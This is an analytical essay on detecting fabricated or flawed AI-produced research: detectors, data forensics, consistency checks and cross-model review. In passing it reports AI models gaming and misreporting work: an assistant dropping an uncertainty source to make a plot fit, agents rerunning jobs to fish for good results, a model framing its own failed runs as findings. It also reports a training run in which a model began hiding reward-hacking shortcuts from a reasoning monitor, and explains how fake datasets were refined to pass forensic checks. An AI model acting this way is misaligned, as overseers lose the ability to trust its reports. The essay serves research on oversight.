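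A detector's performance on fakes from current AI models doesn't reliably predict how well it will catch fakes from newer ones. Among the versions that used only perplexity, the one with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as observer had the highest AUROC on GPT-4o papers. But at the 5% threshold, it caught only 3.0% of the GPT-5.2 fakes while flagging 5.5% of the human papers, so a flagged paper was less likely than average to be a fake. In another experiment, a detector trained on fakes from a different Qwen model scored 0.98 on GPT-4o papers but 0.64 on GPT-5.2 papers.

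One of GPT-5.2's tables suggests why its work is harder to detect. The table compares four systems on four language combinations, and the average it gives for each system is correct. In another invented paper, the model claims to have removed two components from its method, and the resulting scores (0.909 and 0.891) exactly match those in an earlier table for the method without these components. Both sets of results would pass a consistency check. The first table is still suspiciously neat, because each system beats the one above it in every column, but a checker can't reject a paper for that alone.

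As soon as next year's model comes out, a checker could generate a few hundred fake papers with it and retrain the detector on them. This is easy, but it leaves a gap after each release, and a fabricator may use a model that the checker hasn't tried. Until the checker has tested the detector on the new model's fakes, passing it adds little to a paper's credibility. GPT-5.2 is no longer new, since the agents in *Into the Unknown* already included GPT-6 Astra.

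The rate of false alarms can also change from one set of papers to another. When Huang and colleagues ran TAB-AUDIT on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of a leading language-processing conference, it flagged 17. A threshold that flags 5% of honest papers should have flagged about 73 even if none were fabricated. The threshold evidently behaved differently on these papers, so the 17 flags can't be used to estimate how many were fabricated. Huang and colleagues treat a high score only as a reason for someone to look at the paper. They add that taking the median can hide one invented table among several real ones.

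### Invented instrument readings

A long series of instrument readings gives a checker more to examine than a table of averages. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, compared real readings from a short circuit whose voltage was limited by diodes with invented ones. The real readings came from an earlier experiment by two of the three researchers. They asked GPT-5.2 to write programs that would generate the invented readings, which covered ten minutes of voltage, current, resistance and power data. One prompt gave only basic facts about the power supply and equipment, and the other included the full laboratory procedure.

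Under Ohm's law, resistance equals voltage divided by current. For every reading, Kimuya and colleagues subtracted voltage divided by current from the recorded resistance. The typical difference was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the invented data, which is effectively zero, and 0.00578 ohms in the real data. They explain that real instruments make separate errors in voltage and current, so real readings never fit the law perfectly. The invented readings fitted because the model applied the law as an exact rule.

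This difference is much weaker evidence than it looks. The model's programs computed the resistance, as the prompts required, by dividing the voltage by the current. Repeating that division gives the same answer whether the voltage and current are real or invented. In the real data, the power column matches voltage times current to within about 10⁻¹⁵ watts, so the same reasoning would make the real experiment look fake.

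Even the 6 thousandths of an ohm may not come from the instruments. If a program cuts off each resistance after two decimals, the errors are spread between 0 and 0.01 ohms, and their root mean square is 0.01/√3, or 0.00577 ohms, almost exactly the reported figure. The match could be a coincidence, but a checker would have to rule out truncation. A near-perfect fit would be evidence of fabrication if a separate instrument had supposedly measured the resistance.

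The order of the readings is a better clue. In the real data, each voltage reading had a correlation of 0.468 with the one before it, because sensors and power supplies drift gradually. In the data from the simpler prompt, the correlation was only about 0.048, because the program added independent random noise to each reading. This difference doesn't depend on how anyone calculated the resistance. But a checker needs real readings from similar equipment to know what correlation to expect, and a programmer could add gradual drift with a few lines of code.

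The prompt that told the model more about the experiment produced stranger data, which gave the checker new inconsistencies to find. Voltage tended to fall as current rose (a correlation of about −0.77), whereas in an ordinary resistor they rise together. The current also stayed close to one value except for a few extreme readings, probably because the program switched rules depending on whether the diodes were active.

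Kimuya and colleagues also claim that language models have an inherent limit, which they call the Novelty Horizon. In their theory, a model trained to predict text can't generate valid data for an experiment when doing so requires going beyond the range of its training examples, using causal relationships it hasn't learned, or knowing facts from after its training. They argue that larger models and better prompts would not remove the limit.

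Testing one circuit and one model can't establish such a general claim. Kimuya and colleagues didn't inspect GPT-5.2's training data, so they could only assume the circuit wasn't in it. They also didn't give the model the real readings and ask it to improve its programs. Their conclusion is more careful than the general theory, because they claim strong limitations only under the conditions they tested.

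No person or AI system can reliably invent the correct results of a truly new experiment, because those results aren't known yet. The checker doesn't know them either, so invented readings can be wrong without looking wrong. Even if a model can't predict the correct results, its fabrications won't necessarily be detectable.

### Which numbers language models prefer

Digit tests did badly at detecting the Stroop data that psychologists invented, but language models might have stronger number biases than people. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, measured how 18 families of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) choose a random whole number. Earlier researchers had mostly asked a model many times and counted its answers, but Ansari calculated the chance of each answer from the model's probabilities. For 17, this is the probability of writing "17" multiplied by the probability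 of then stopping.

Models that had only learned to predict text chose multiples of 10 about as often as expected by chance. After instruction tuning, which turns such models into assistants, they chose multiples of 10 at most 12% as often as expected by chance. Tuned models also almost never chose the first or last number in the range. When choosing between 1 and 100, they typically gave odd numbers about twice as much probability as even ones.

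If someone asked a tuned model for 200 random numbers from 1 to 100, one at a time, it would produce at most about two multiples of 10 between 10 and 90, while chance would produce about 18. A simple count would expose this. However, when a model fabricates a whole column of data, the numbers it has already written are in its context, so the results may differ from those it gives when asked for each number separately. The example also differs from real measurements, which usually aren't spread evenly between two limits.

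The favourite numbers vary too. Most tuned models chose 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 10, but over wider ranges fewer than half of the set-ups Ansari tested shared any one favourite. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini preferred 47, 57, 42 and 73, the same numbers as the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. A preference may therefore persist from one of a company's models to the next, but a checker can't use one list of suspicious numbers for every model.

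In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained each digit from 0 to 9 equally often, but the models wrote too many small digits. Mistral-7B, for example, often used the digit 1 more than 12% of the time instead of 10%. The bias was stronger at the first wrong digit of an incorrect answer, where the digits closely followed Benford's law. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a large collection of training text. Disabling a few of the model's internal units that favoured particular digits corrected some of its mistakes.

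This could make Benford's law less useful for detecting AI fabrication, because a model's invented numbers may follow the law anyway and pass a test meant to catch human ones. Shao and colleagues didn't test invented datasets, so this is only a possibility. The overall bias is also small. Telling a rate of 12% from one of 10% with reasonable confidence takes about 900 digits, more than most tables contain. The bias is stronger at the first wrong digit, but a checker who doesn't know the right answer can't use it.

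None of these habits will appear if the model uses a random number generator, as GPT-5.2's programs did for the noise in the circuit data. The checker then has to look for mistakes in the program's assumptions, such as noise that never drifts. AI agents can run code, so digit preferences are probably most useful for catching a chatbot that types out a table directly.

### Real measurements can still be wrong

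All these tests look for signs that no measurement took place, so an AI agent that really runs a flawed experiment will usually pass them even if its conclusion is false.

For example, suppose an agent compares its own language-processing method with an older one. It spends days tuning its own method but runs the older one with default settings. Its method wins by an average of 1.2 points. The gains are uneven, some scores get worse, and repeated runs differ by believable amounts, because the agent ran every test. TAB-AUDIT would find no missing measurements. The conclusion that the new method is better could still be wrong, since the older one might have won with equally careful tuning.

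The short circuit could go wrong in the same way. If the current sensor reads 10% too high, every calculated resistance will be about 9% too low. The readings will still drift like real ones and contain real noise. A checker could find the mistake by measuring a resistor of known value, but not by testing whether the readings look real.

Some flawed experiments produce odd numbers. Someone might have invented the score of 98.6 in the small example table from Huang and colleagues, but it could also be a program's real result after the test answers leaked into its training data. A detector that flagged the table would be right that something was wrong in both cases, though only the first is fabrication. Such a detector can catch errors large enough to look implausible, but not an unfair comparison that adds 1.2 points to a score.

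The opposite mistake would be to conclude that someone lied because a test correctly finds that the data weren't measured. The circuit data from GPT-5.2 would be acceptable in a paper that called them a simulation, so whether anyone lied depends on how the paper describes their source.

Tests for fabricated data may therefore miss most of the mistakes that current agents make. Many of the misplaced numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced to the agents' files were presumably real measurements, so they would have the irregularities of real data.

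### How to settle the question

A decisive test would compare four groups of papers on the same topics. Human researchers would run and write up sound experiments for one group. AI agents would write the other three: one about sound experiments they had run, one about experiments they had run with a deliberate flaw, and one about experiments they had never run. All the papers should use the same table layout so that a detector can't rely on the number of rows and columns.

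A detector that flagged the invented papers but passed the agents' sound ones would be responding to the lack of measurements, while one that flagged both would only be recognising AI authorship. Testing it on the flawed experiments would show how well it could also find errors. If the argument so far is right, most of the flawed experiments would pass, except those with implausibly good results.

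The researchers would also have to freeze the detector and its threshold before testing it on later models, and repeat the test with each new generation. They should report how many fakes it catches while flagging no more than 1% of sound papers, since a high AUROC can hide a failure like the one with GPT-5.2. A detection rate that held up over several generations would suggest that fabrication leaves a lasting trace, while one that kept collapsing until someone retrained the detector would suggest that the trace is specific to particular models.

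For instrument data, several laboratories could supply readings from the same kind of equipment, including some from a badly calibrated sensor. A model would invent more readings from a full description of the equipment, once with no real examples and once with a few to imitate. The checkers would then sort all the readings without knowing which laboratory, if any, had produced each one.

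## Whether unintended AI mistakes show up as inconsistencies

Finding mistakes in a real but flawed experiment requires different clues from those left by fabricated data. Contradictions are an obvious candidate. For example, the misplaced numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced disagree with the agents' own files. It is less clear whether reasoning errors also contradict anything a checker can see.

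### Answers that cannot all be right

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) presents a way to test AI systems on questions nobody knows the answer to. The tester asks several questions whose true answers must satisfy a known relationship, then checks whether the system's answers satisfy it. For example, a team can't win the football World Cup without surviving the group stage. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 tournament but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast must be wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

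Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, for inconsistencies. Leela scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the score. In 200,000 randomly generated positions of this kind, it changed the score by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases, or about 180 positions. When the researchers used an algorithm to search for failures instead of generating positions at random, they found up to nine times as many.

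Some of these failures matter in real games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After the move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%, because the move let White go for checkmate. An amateur could notice this contradiction without being able to say what Black should have played.

A trader can also make a guaranteed profit from a forecaster whose probabilities contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite a probability of 0.5. The forecaster will therefore pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If a trader sells the forecaster both tickets for $1.10, exactly one will pay out, so the forecaster loses 10 cents whatever happens.

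Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a more refined version of this sure loss to measure inconsistency. Their trader bets against the forecaster through an automated market, whose pricing rule makes errors near 0 and 1 more expensive. If the forecaster gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, the trader's guaranteed profit is:

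V = −2 × ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

If a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5, V is about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues chose for failing a check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is 0.1 away from 1, but their V is almost six times as large. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the check on more than half of such pairs.

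If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.9 and its opposite 0.1, V is zero even if the event never happens. A forecaster could do this for a hundred different events and pass all hundred checks even if none of them happened.

The same holds for any consistency check. Answers can't all be true if they contradict each other, but they can agree and still be wrong. Passing a check rules out only the errors that would have caused the contradiction it tests for.

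Consistency can still be a useful sign of quality. Paleka and colleagues compared several models' inconsistency with their Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). The most informative check tested whether the chance of P, multiplied by the chance of Q if P happens, equalled the chance of both. Across the models, inconsistency on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with worse forecasting on questions from prediction websites, and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the check that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more inconsistent models tended to forecast slightly better.

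One possible reason is that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass the simple check by answering 50% to every question. That strategy fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and the forecaster would have answered 0.5.

These correlations describe whole models, and only a small number of models were tested. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, but this doesn't help someone decide whether to believe a particular forecast. Paleka and colleagues also tried using the trader's best bets to correct a model's forecasts. This turns forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 into roughly 0.55 and 0.45. The corrected forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to correct them, but not reliably more accurate.

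A checker can do better by also testing relations that come from knowledge of the subject. For example, advertising can't increase sales that have already happened, so a checker could take the retailer whose advertising seemed to return 1,099% and rerun the regression with next month's advertising in place of this month's. Since the retailer sets each budget as a fixed fraction of the previous month's sales, next month's advertising would predict this month's sales perfectly. The original analysis is internally consistent but conflicts with this result. Economists often run such tests routinely, so the checker wouldn't need to suspect the budget rule in advance, though someone would have to know that the test exists and applies here.

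### Asking the same model again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If those answers conflict, at least one is wrong. Small differences may not matter much. For example, Paleka and colleagues wouldn't reject an election model for giving a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next.

Running the same task again should work well for catching answers that have no basis in the input. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, for example, gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C for a file with no data in it. A second run would probably have produced a different number, since nothing in the file determined the answer.

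But repetition doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. Taking the majority answer from repeated runs favours the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly on 60% of runs, the majority answer from 15 runs will be right about 79% of the time. On a harder question that the model gets right on only 40% of runs, the majority will be right about 21% of the time, so a checker would do better to ask once.

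Repeating the experiment is often more informative than asking the AI the same question again. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research organisation Epoch AI gave two agents, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training language models. Neither came close to matching a method that human researchers had recently published. Both reported inflated results because they had rerun nearly identical training runs, which made a useless method more likely to look good by chance.

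The effect can be large. Suppose the scores of training runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The best of ten runs will then beat the average by about 0.8 points, even if the new method does nothing. Every score in the report would be a real measurement, and the report could be free of contradictions. A checker who reran the winning set-up from several new random starting points would see most of the gain disappear.

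Owen and Bye found the problem by reading the agents' submissions and transcripts. Fable 5 had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye are unsure whether to call this cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. An agent that honestly didn't understand the problem would have produced the same numbers, and the same rerun would expose it.

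### Asking a different model

A second model is useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose an agent and a second model answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no research questions, each gets 100 wrong, and a person investigates whenever they disagree. How much this helps depends on how many errors they share.

| Errors that both models make | First model's errors exposed by disagreement | Share of agreed answers that are right |
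|---|---|---|
| 10 (independent errors) | 90 | 98.8% |
| 60 | 40 | 93.5% |
| 90 | 10 | 90.8% |

Without a second opinion, 90% of the agent's answers are right. If the models share 90 errors, their agreement adds almost nothing to that.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures overlap by how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would match one time in three. The study found substantially more overlap between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. It also found more overlap between more accurate models, which is a problem for checking a strong model's work because the natural choice of checker is another strong model. Some of this overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both give the right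 answer to a wrongly keyed question are recorded as sharing an error.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a more extreme figure from a benchmark of legal questions. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the 15 models were each right only 75% of the time but made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

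At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The study's inference that the models collectively know the answers is too generous, because on a test with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guesses would be right 98.7% of the time.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. If three forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of 3/(1 + 2r) independent forecasters, or about 1.2 when r is 0.77. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1.3.

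The study compares this correlation of 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters, but the comparison may exaggerate the difference. Two sensible forecasters who both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads will always miss by the same amount in the same direction. Some of the 0.77 may therefore reflect events that nobody could have predicted, and the share of such events can differ between the human and AI studies.

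None of these measurements come from research papers, where a reviewer can examine the reasoning as well as the answer. A second model that would have made the same mistake might still catch it when reading the first model's calculation, or it might accept the calculation. The figures are a good reason not to treat agreement between models as independent confirmation, but they don't measure how many errors a model would catch as a reviewer.

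A model's opinion of its own work is probably the least useful check on it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that people do at Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. An agent like this may approve a mistaken analysis even when it has a sound one to compare it with.

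### Programs that search papers for errors

Researchers have started to measure how well AI systems find mistakes in whole papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of manuscripts with errors that their authors had acknowledged or a retraction notice had described. Systems are usually scored on recall, the share of these known errors they find, and the best early result was 21.1%.

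Systems have improved a lot since then. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports tests on 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT, which contained 29 known errors in equations or proofs. It concludes that one language model request per paper would have caught more than half of the errors.

The study compares this result with the earlier 21.1%, but the two may not be directly comparable. Finding six of the 29 errors would give 20.7% and finding seven would give 24.1%, so no single run on these errors could score 21.1%. The figure is presumably an average over several runs, or comes from a different set of SPOT papers. The sample is also small, so a system that found 15 of the 29 errors could plausibly have a true recall on similar papers of anywhere from about 34% to 69%.

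Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. The graders, which were AI systems, checked only whether each report included the known error, so a system that listed dozens of doubtful points would have a good chance of including it. If one paper in ten contains a serious error, a system that finds half of these errors and raises three false alarms per paper will produce 50 correct warnings and 3,000 false ones across 1,000 papers. An expert might still find this worthwhile, since checking a specific warning can be much quicker than reading a whole proof, but nobody could assume a warning was correct without checking it.

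False alarms are hard to count in SPOT because a paper may contain real errors that nobody has recorded. A system may also receive credit for pointing to the right theorem while giving an irrelevant reason. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* recommends that experts review whatever the models flag.

SPOT contains human mistakes that somebody had already noticed. If human readers and AI systems both miss some mistakes, those never enter the benchmark, so recall on SPOT is probably higher than recall on all serious errors. The tests of Google's tool also covered only equations and proofs, where people can usually agree on whether something is wrong. A system could do well on these tests and still miss an unfair comparison in an experiment.

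Checkers that can rerun the work have an advantage over those that only read it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 AI agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing each other's. Most of the studies involved training or probing small language models, so other agents could test the results by running code. Maier concludes that the agents checked results reliably when they ran code. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of announcing a result.

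This is encouraging and suggests that the habit of accepting first attempts isn't universal. Perhaps agents correct themselves more readily when a new run contradicts what they wrote than when they only reread it. But the number of corrections doesn't show how many mistakes remained, and rerunning an unfair comparison will usually give the same unfair result.

### A physicist's two weeks with Claude

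In *vibe physics*, Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, gives the most detailed account of checking an AI research assistant. Beginning in December 2025, he spent about two weeks guiding Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a research project using only written instructions. When electrons and positrons collide, they produce a spray of other particles, and physicists describe the shape of the spray with a number called the C-parameter. The standard approximations break down at one value of this number, and the project was to repair the prediction there. Schwartz chose this project partly because he was confident he could do the calculation himself.

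After three days, Claude had produced a 20-page draft. The equations seemed right and the plots looked as expected, but Schwartz writes that he had not yet actually read it.

Some mistakes were plain contradictions. Claude often put formulas in the paper that didn't match its own notes, and Schwartz found these by making it compare the two, section by section. Other mistakes were harder to see, because Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match. For one plot, Schwartz had asked for a band showing the combined effect of three sources of uncertainty. Claude decided that one source made the band too wide and left it out, then smoothed the curve. The correct plot took many more checks to produce and looked similar to the faked one, so even an expert could not have told them apart by their general appearance.

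The most serious mistake was in the paper's central formula, which Claude had taken from a different physical system without adapting it. All the later results followed from this formula, so they could agree with each other and still be wrong. Claude didn't find the mistake, and Schwartz missed it at first because the formula looked natural. He caught it when he reviewed a revised draft, then needed hours to confirm it. Once he told Claude which part was wrong and asked for a derivation from first principles, Claude corrected the formula.

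Schwartz then had Claude run the field's standard cross-checks, which exposed more bugs in the equations and the code. In one check, the first terms of the new formula's series expansion must match the results of the older approximation that it refines. In another, the final prediction must not depend, beyond the accuracy of the approximation, on an energy scale that physicists choose arbitrarily during the calculation. Claude didn't know which checks to run, but it ran each one that Schwartz named in only about five minutes.

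Schwartz also had OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini check the detailed calculations. They caught some of Claude's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong. He took agreement among all three as a good sign, but he still found a few places where all three had missed the same terms. For instance, none of them could remove a stray log(4π).

In this project, an expert's reading caught the worst error, and consistency checks caught many of the others. The cross-checks might also have exposed the error in the central formula if Schwartz had run them first. Physics has unusually many relations that a correct result must satisfy. For example, an arbitrary energy scale must cancel out, and someone reviewing the literature on self-control has no comparable check.

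This is one expert's experience with a model that is now a year old. Newer models are much more capable but still make mistakes of this general kind. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work. Each model had one attempt per task and about the same background information as a new employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). One task involved a pilot experiment on other AI models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra set those models' output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

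The 22% was a correct count, and checking it against the files would have confirmed it. Repeating the experiment with the same limit would probably have given a similar figure. A checker could have exposed the mistake by looking at where the failed runs stopped, or by rerunning them with a higher limit. Either check is easy, and a program could apply it to every experiment of this type. It is harder to think of such a check for each of the many ways an experiment can go wrong.

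### Counting the mistakes that leave no contradiction

To measure how often this difficulty matters, researchers could collect several hundred projects that AI agents had carried out in good faith and have experts examine a random sample as closely as Schwartz examined Claude's paper. The experts would classify every serious mistake they found as an error of bookkeeping, calculation, experimental design or interpretation. They should not see the results of any automatic check until they had finished.

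Another team would then apply the checks to the same projects: a search for contradictions within the paper, repeated runs by the same agent, reviews by models from the same developer and from other developers, and the field's standard cross-checks. They would count the mistakes each check exposed and the false alarms it raised. The most important figure would be the share of serious mistakes that passed every check. With 100 serious mistakes, they could estimate this share to within about 10 percentage points.

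The study should use mistakes that agents really made, because researchers who plant mistakes tend to choose kinds that people already know about, which may be easier to find. But experts will overlook some of the agents' own mistakes, so the study also needs projects whose results can be checked without relying on anyone's judgement. Researchers could generate a dataset with a known cause hidden in it, as in the retailer's case, or ask agents to predict an alloy's strength, then make the alloy and measure it. Paleka and colleagues have prepared one such test for forecasters, with 3,000 consistency checks on questions that will resolve by the end of 2028.

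If the checks exposed most errors of interpretation with a tolerable number of false alarms, Bowkis and colleagues' worry about hidden errors would apply much less to current agents. If they caught nearly all the misplaced numbers but few of the wrong conclusions, an agent's paper could pass every check and still need an expert to read it. The researchers would have to repeat the study as models improve, because the remaining errors may become fewer and more similar across models.

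## What happens when the producer knows the test or is trained against it

Most of the results so far come from producers that nobody had prepared for the test. Huang and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-4o for complete papers but didn't ask it to evade TAB-AUDIT. An adaptive producer is a person or AI system whose work changes to fit the checks it faces, either on purpose or through training. TAB-AUDIT caught far fewer fakes by GPT-5.2, even though that model hadn't been set up to evade it, so an adaptive producer could be even harder to catch.

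### A limit on every test

If a fabricator imitated genuine data perfectly, nobody could detect the fraud from the data alone. Even when the imitation is imperfect, there is a mathematical limit on how well any test can detect it.

The limit depends on how much the two sources of data differ, as measured by the total variation distance (TV). *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines TV as the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two sources. Suppose 10% of genuine datasets and 30% of fabricated ones have no missing values, and the two kinds are otherwise alike. TV is then 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Identical sources have a TV of 0, and sources that never produce the same dataset have a TV of 1.

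Any test, however complicated, sorts all possible datasets into those it flags and those it passes. A flag is therefore an event. Its probability is the detection rate if the data are fabricated and the false positive rate if they are genuine. Since TV is the largest gap for any event, the gap for this one can't be larger:

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV

If the total variation distance between genuine and fabricated datasets is 0.2, a test that flags 5% of genuine datasets can catch at most 25% of fabricated ones. An editor who ran this test on 1,000 papers, 20 of them fabricated, would on average catch at most five of the 20 and wrongly flag 49 genuine papers, so at best about one warning in 11 would be correct.

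The same inequality limits the AUROC. Moving a test's threshold changes both rates, and the AUROC is the area under the curve of the detection rate plotted against the false positive rate. On a square with sides of 1, this curve can rise at most TV above the diagonal. The area it can't reach is a triangle in the upper left corner with two sides of length 1 − TV, so:

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

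For a TV of 0.2, this gives 0.68. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived the bound for detectors of AI-written text in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, but it holds for any two sources. They point out that catching 90% of fakes while flagging only 1% of genuine work requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The bound does not establish how hard it is for a fabricator to make TV small. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better language models produce text closer to human text. Their estimates of TV did fall as models grew, both for small networks trained on an artificial language and for OpenAI's GPT-2 models, although they say that the true value is extremely hard to estimate. Text is also easier to imitate because a language model trains on a huge amount of human text, whereas someone inventing the results of a new experiment has no examples of the real results to learn from.

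*Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* compares data that GPT-4o invented about surgical patients with a real database, VitalDB. Given only a verbal description, GPT-4o produced data that the study calls realistic. When the researchers also supplied summary statistics from VitalDB, the invented data aligned closely with the real data. A fabricator can therefore get quite close to real data for a well-documented kind of patient, though matching each variable's average and spread doesn't guarantee that the relations between variables are right.

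A checker who doesn't know the genuine process will also usually do worse than the bound allows. The best possible test compares how probable a dataset is under each of the two sources, as Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, so it requires knowing both probabilities.

Chakraborty and colleagues' main argument is more hopeful for checkers. The bound applies to whatever a checker examines at once, and a collection of datasets from one producer is easier to judge than a single dataset. In the example with missing values, a checker could look at 20 datasets from each producer and flag anyone with at least four that had no missing values. This would catch 89% of the fabricators and wrongly flag 13% of the honest researchers, raising the gap from 0.2 to 0.76. The number of datasets needed rises quickly as fakes improve, and by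 their estimate it roughly quadruples when TV halves.

AI agents write enough papers for this to be practical. But the calculation assumes that every dataset is an independent draw from the same source, and an adaptive producer may change how it produces data partway through.

### Invented patients

In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025), Taloni, Coco and colleagues tested what happens when the producer knows the checks. They had GPT-4o invent data for three fictional clinical studies, each comparing two treatments for an eye disease. They first made 12 datasets with ordinary prompts and checked them for signs of fabrication. They then used their findings to write detailed instructions for a customised version of the model, had it make 12 more datasets, and repeated the checks.

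Of the 304 tests on the first 12 datasets, 103 (33.9%) found a sign of fabrication. Some signs were plain mistakes, such as names that didn't match the patient's sex and first visits that fell on weekends. Others were statistical, such as repetitive last digits and almost uncorrelated variables. After the refinement, only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) found a sign. The number of signs therefore fell by 86%. Taloni and colleagues describe this as 29.3% fewer signs, but that figure is the difference in percentage points. Four of the 12 refined datasets passed as authentic, while others still had suspiciously shaped distributions or other problems.

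Fourteen signs may be no more than genuine data would show. If every test had a false positive rate of 5%, 304 tests on genuine data would produce about 15 signs. The comparison is rough because some tests, such as the one for names, should almost never flag a genuine dataset.

The same kind of examination was used to refine the instructions and then to judge the resulting datasets. The four datasets passed tests that the instructions were meant to satisfy, so it is unclear how they would do on a test that wasn't used in developing the instructions. Each dataset was put through about 25 tests on average, and data can pass that many and still differ greatly from genuine data in some other respect.

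Matthias Wjst, one of the study's co-authors, had argued earlier that producing a credible fake dataset is "much more complicated" than headlines suggest. Some of the same researchers had previously used a language model to invent a trial of two kinds of cornea transplant, and a news article in *Nature* said such tools would make it very easy for any researcher to create fake measurements. Wjst replied in Science Surf's *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* (an RCT is a randomised controlled trial). With a quick script, he found seven flaws in the invented trial, including no missing values, an implausible number of 17-year-olds and operations at weekends.

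That reply concerned data that nobody had refined. The later study, which Wjst presents in Science Surf's *Fighting AI with AI*, suggests that many such flaws disappear once the producer knows about them. Still, refining the data required people who understood forensic tests, and only a third of their datasets passed. GPT-4o is also old by now, and a current model would probably need less help.

### Adaptation without intent

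A producer can also adapt without anyone intending it. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

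The run was small and not part of any released model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during training. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126. The silent ones would have risen from 11 to 46, while the ones that the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who relied on the reasoning would have thought that the model was misbehaving slightly less, when it was actually misbehaving more. (The 61% is a much larger fall because it measures how often shortcut-related terms appeared, and a model can mention a shortcut once instead of several times.)

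In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably made the model stop mentioning them.

Training makes whatever earns a reward more common. When the reward is for passing a check, a sound output earns the same reward as one with a flaw that the check misses.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 reports, of which 700 are sound. A check flags 240 of the 300 flawed reports and, for simplicity, none of the sound ones. Of the 760 reports that pass, 60 are flawed, or 8%. The developer then trains the model until every report passes. If half of the 240 flagged reports become sound and the other half become flawed in ways the check misses, 180 of the 1,000 reports are now flawed. The model writes fewer flawed reports than before, but the check no longer flags any of them, and a report that passes now has an 18% chance of being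 flawed, up from 8%.

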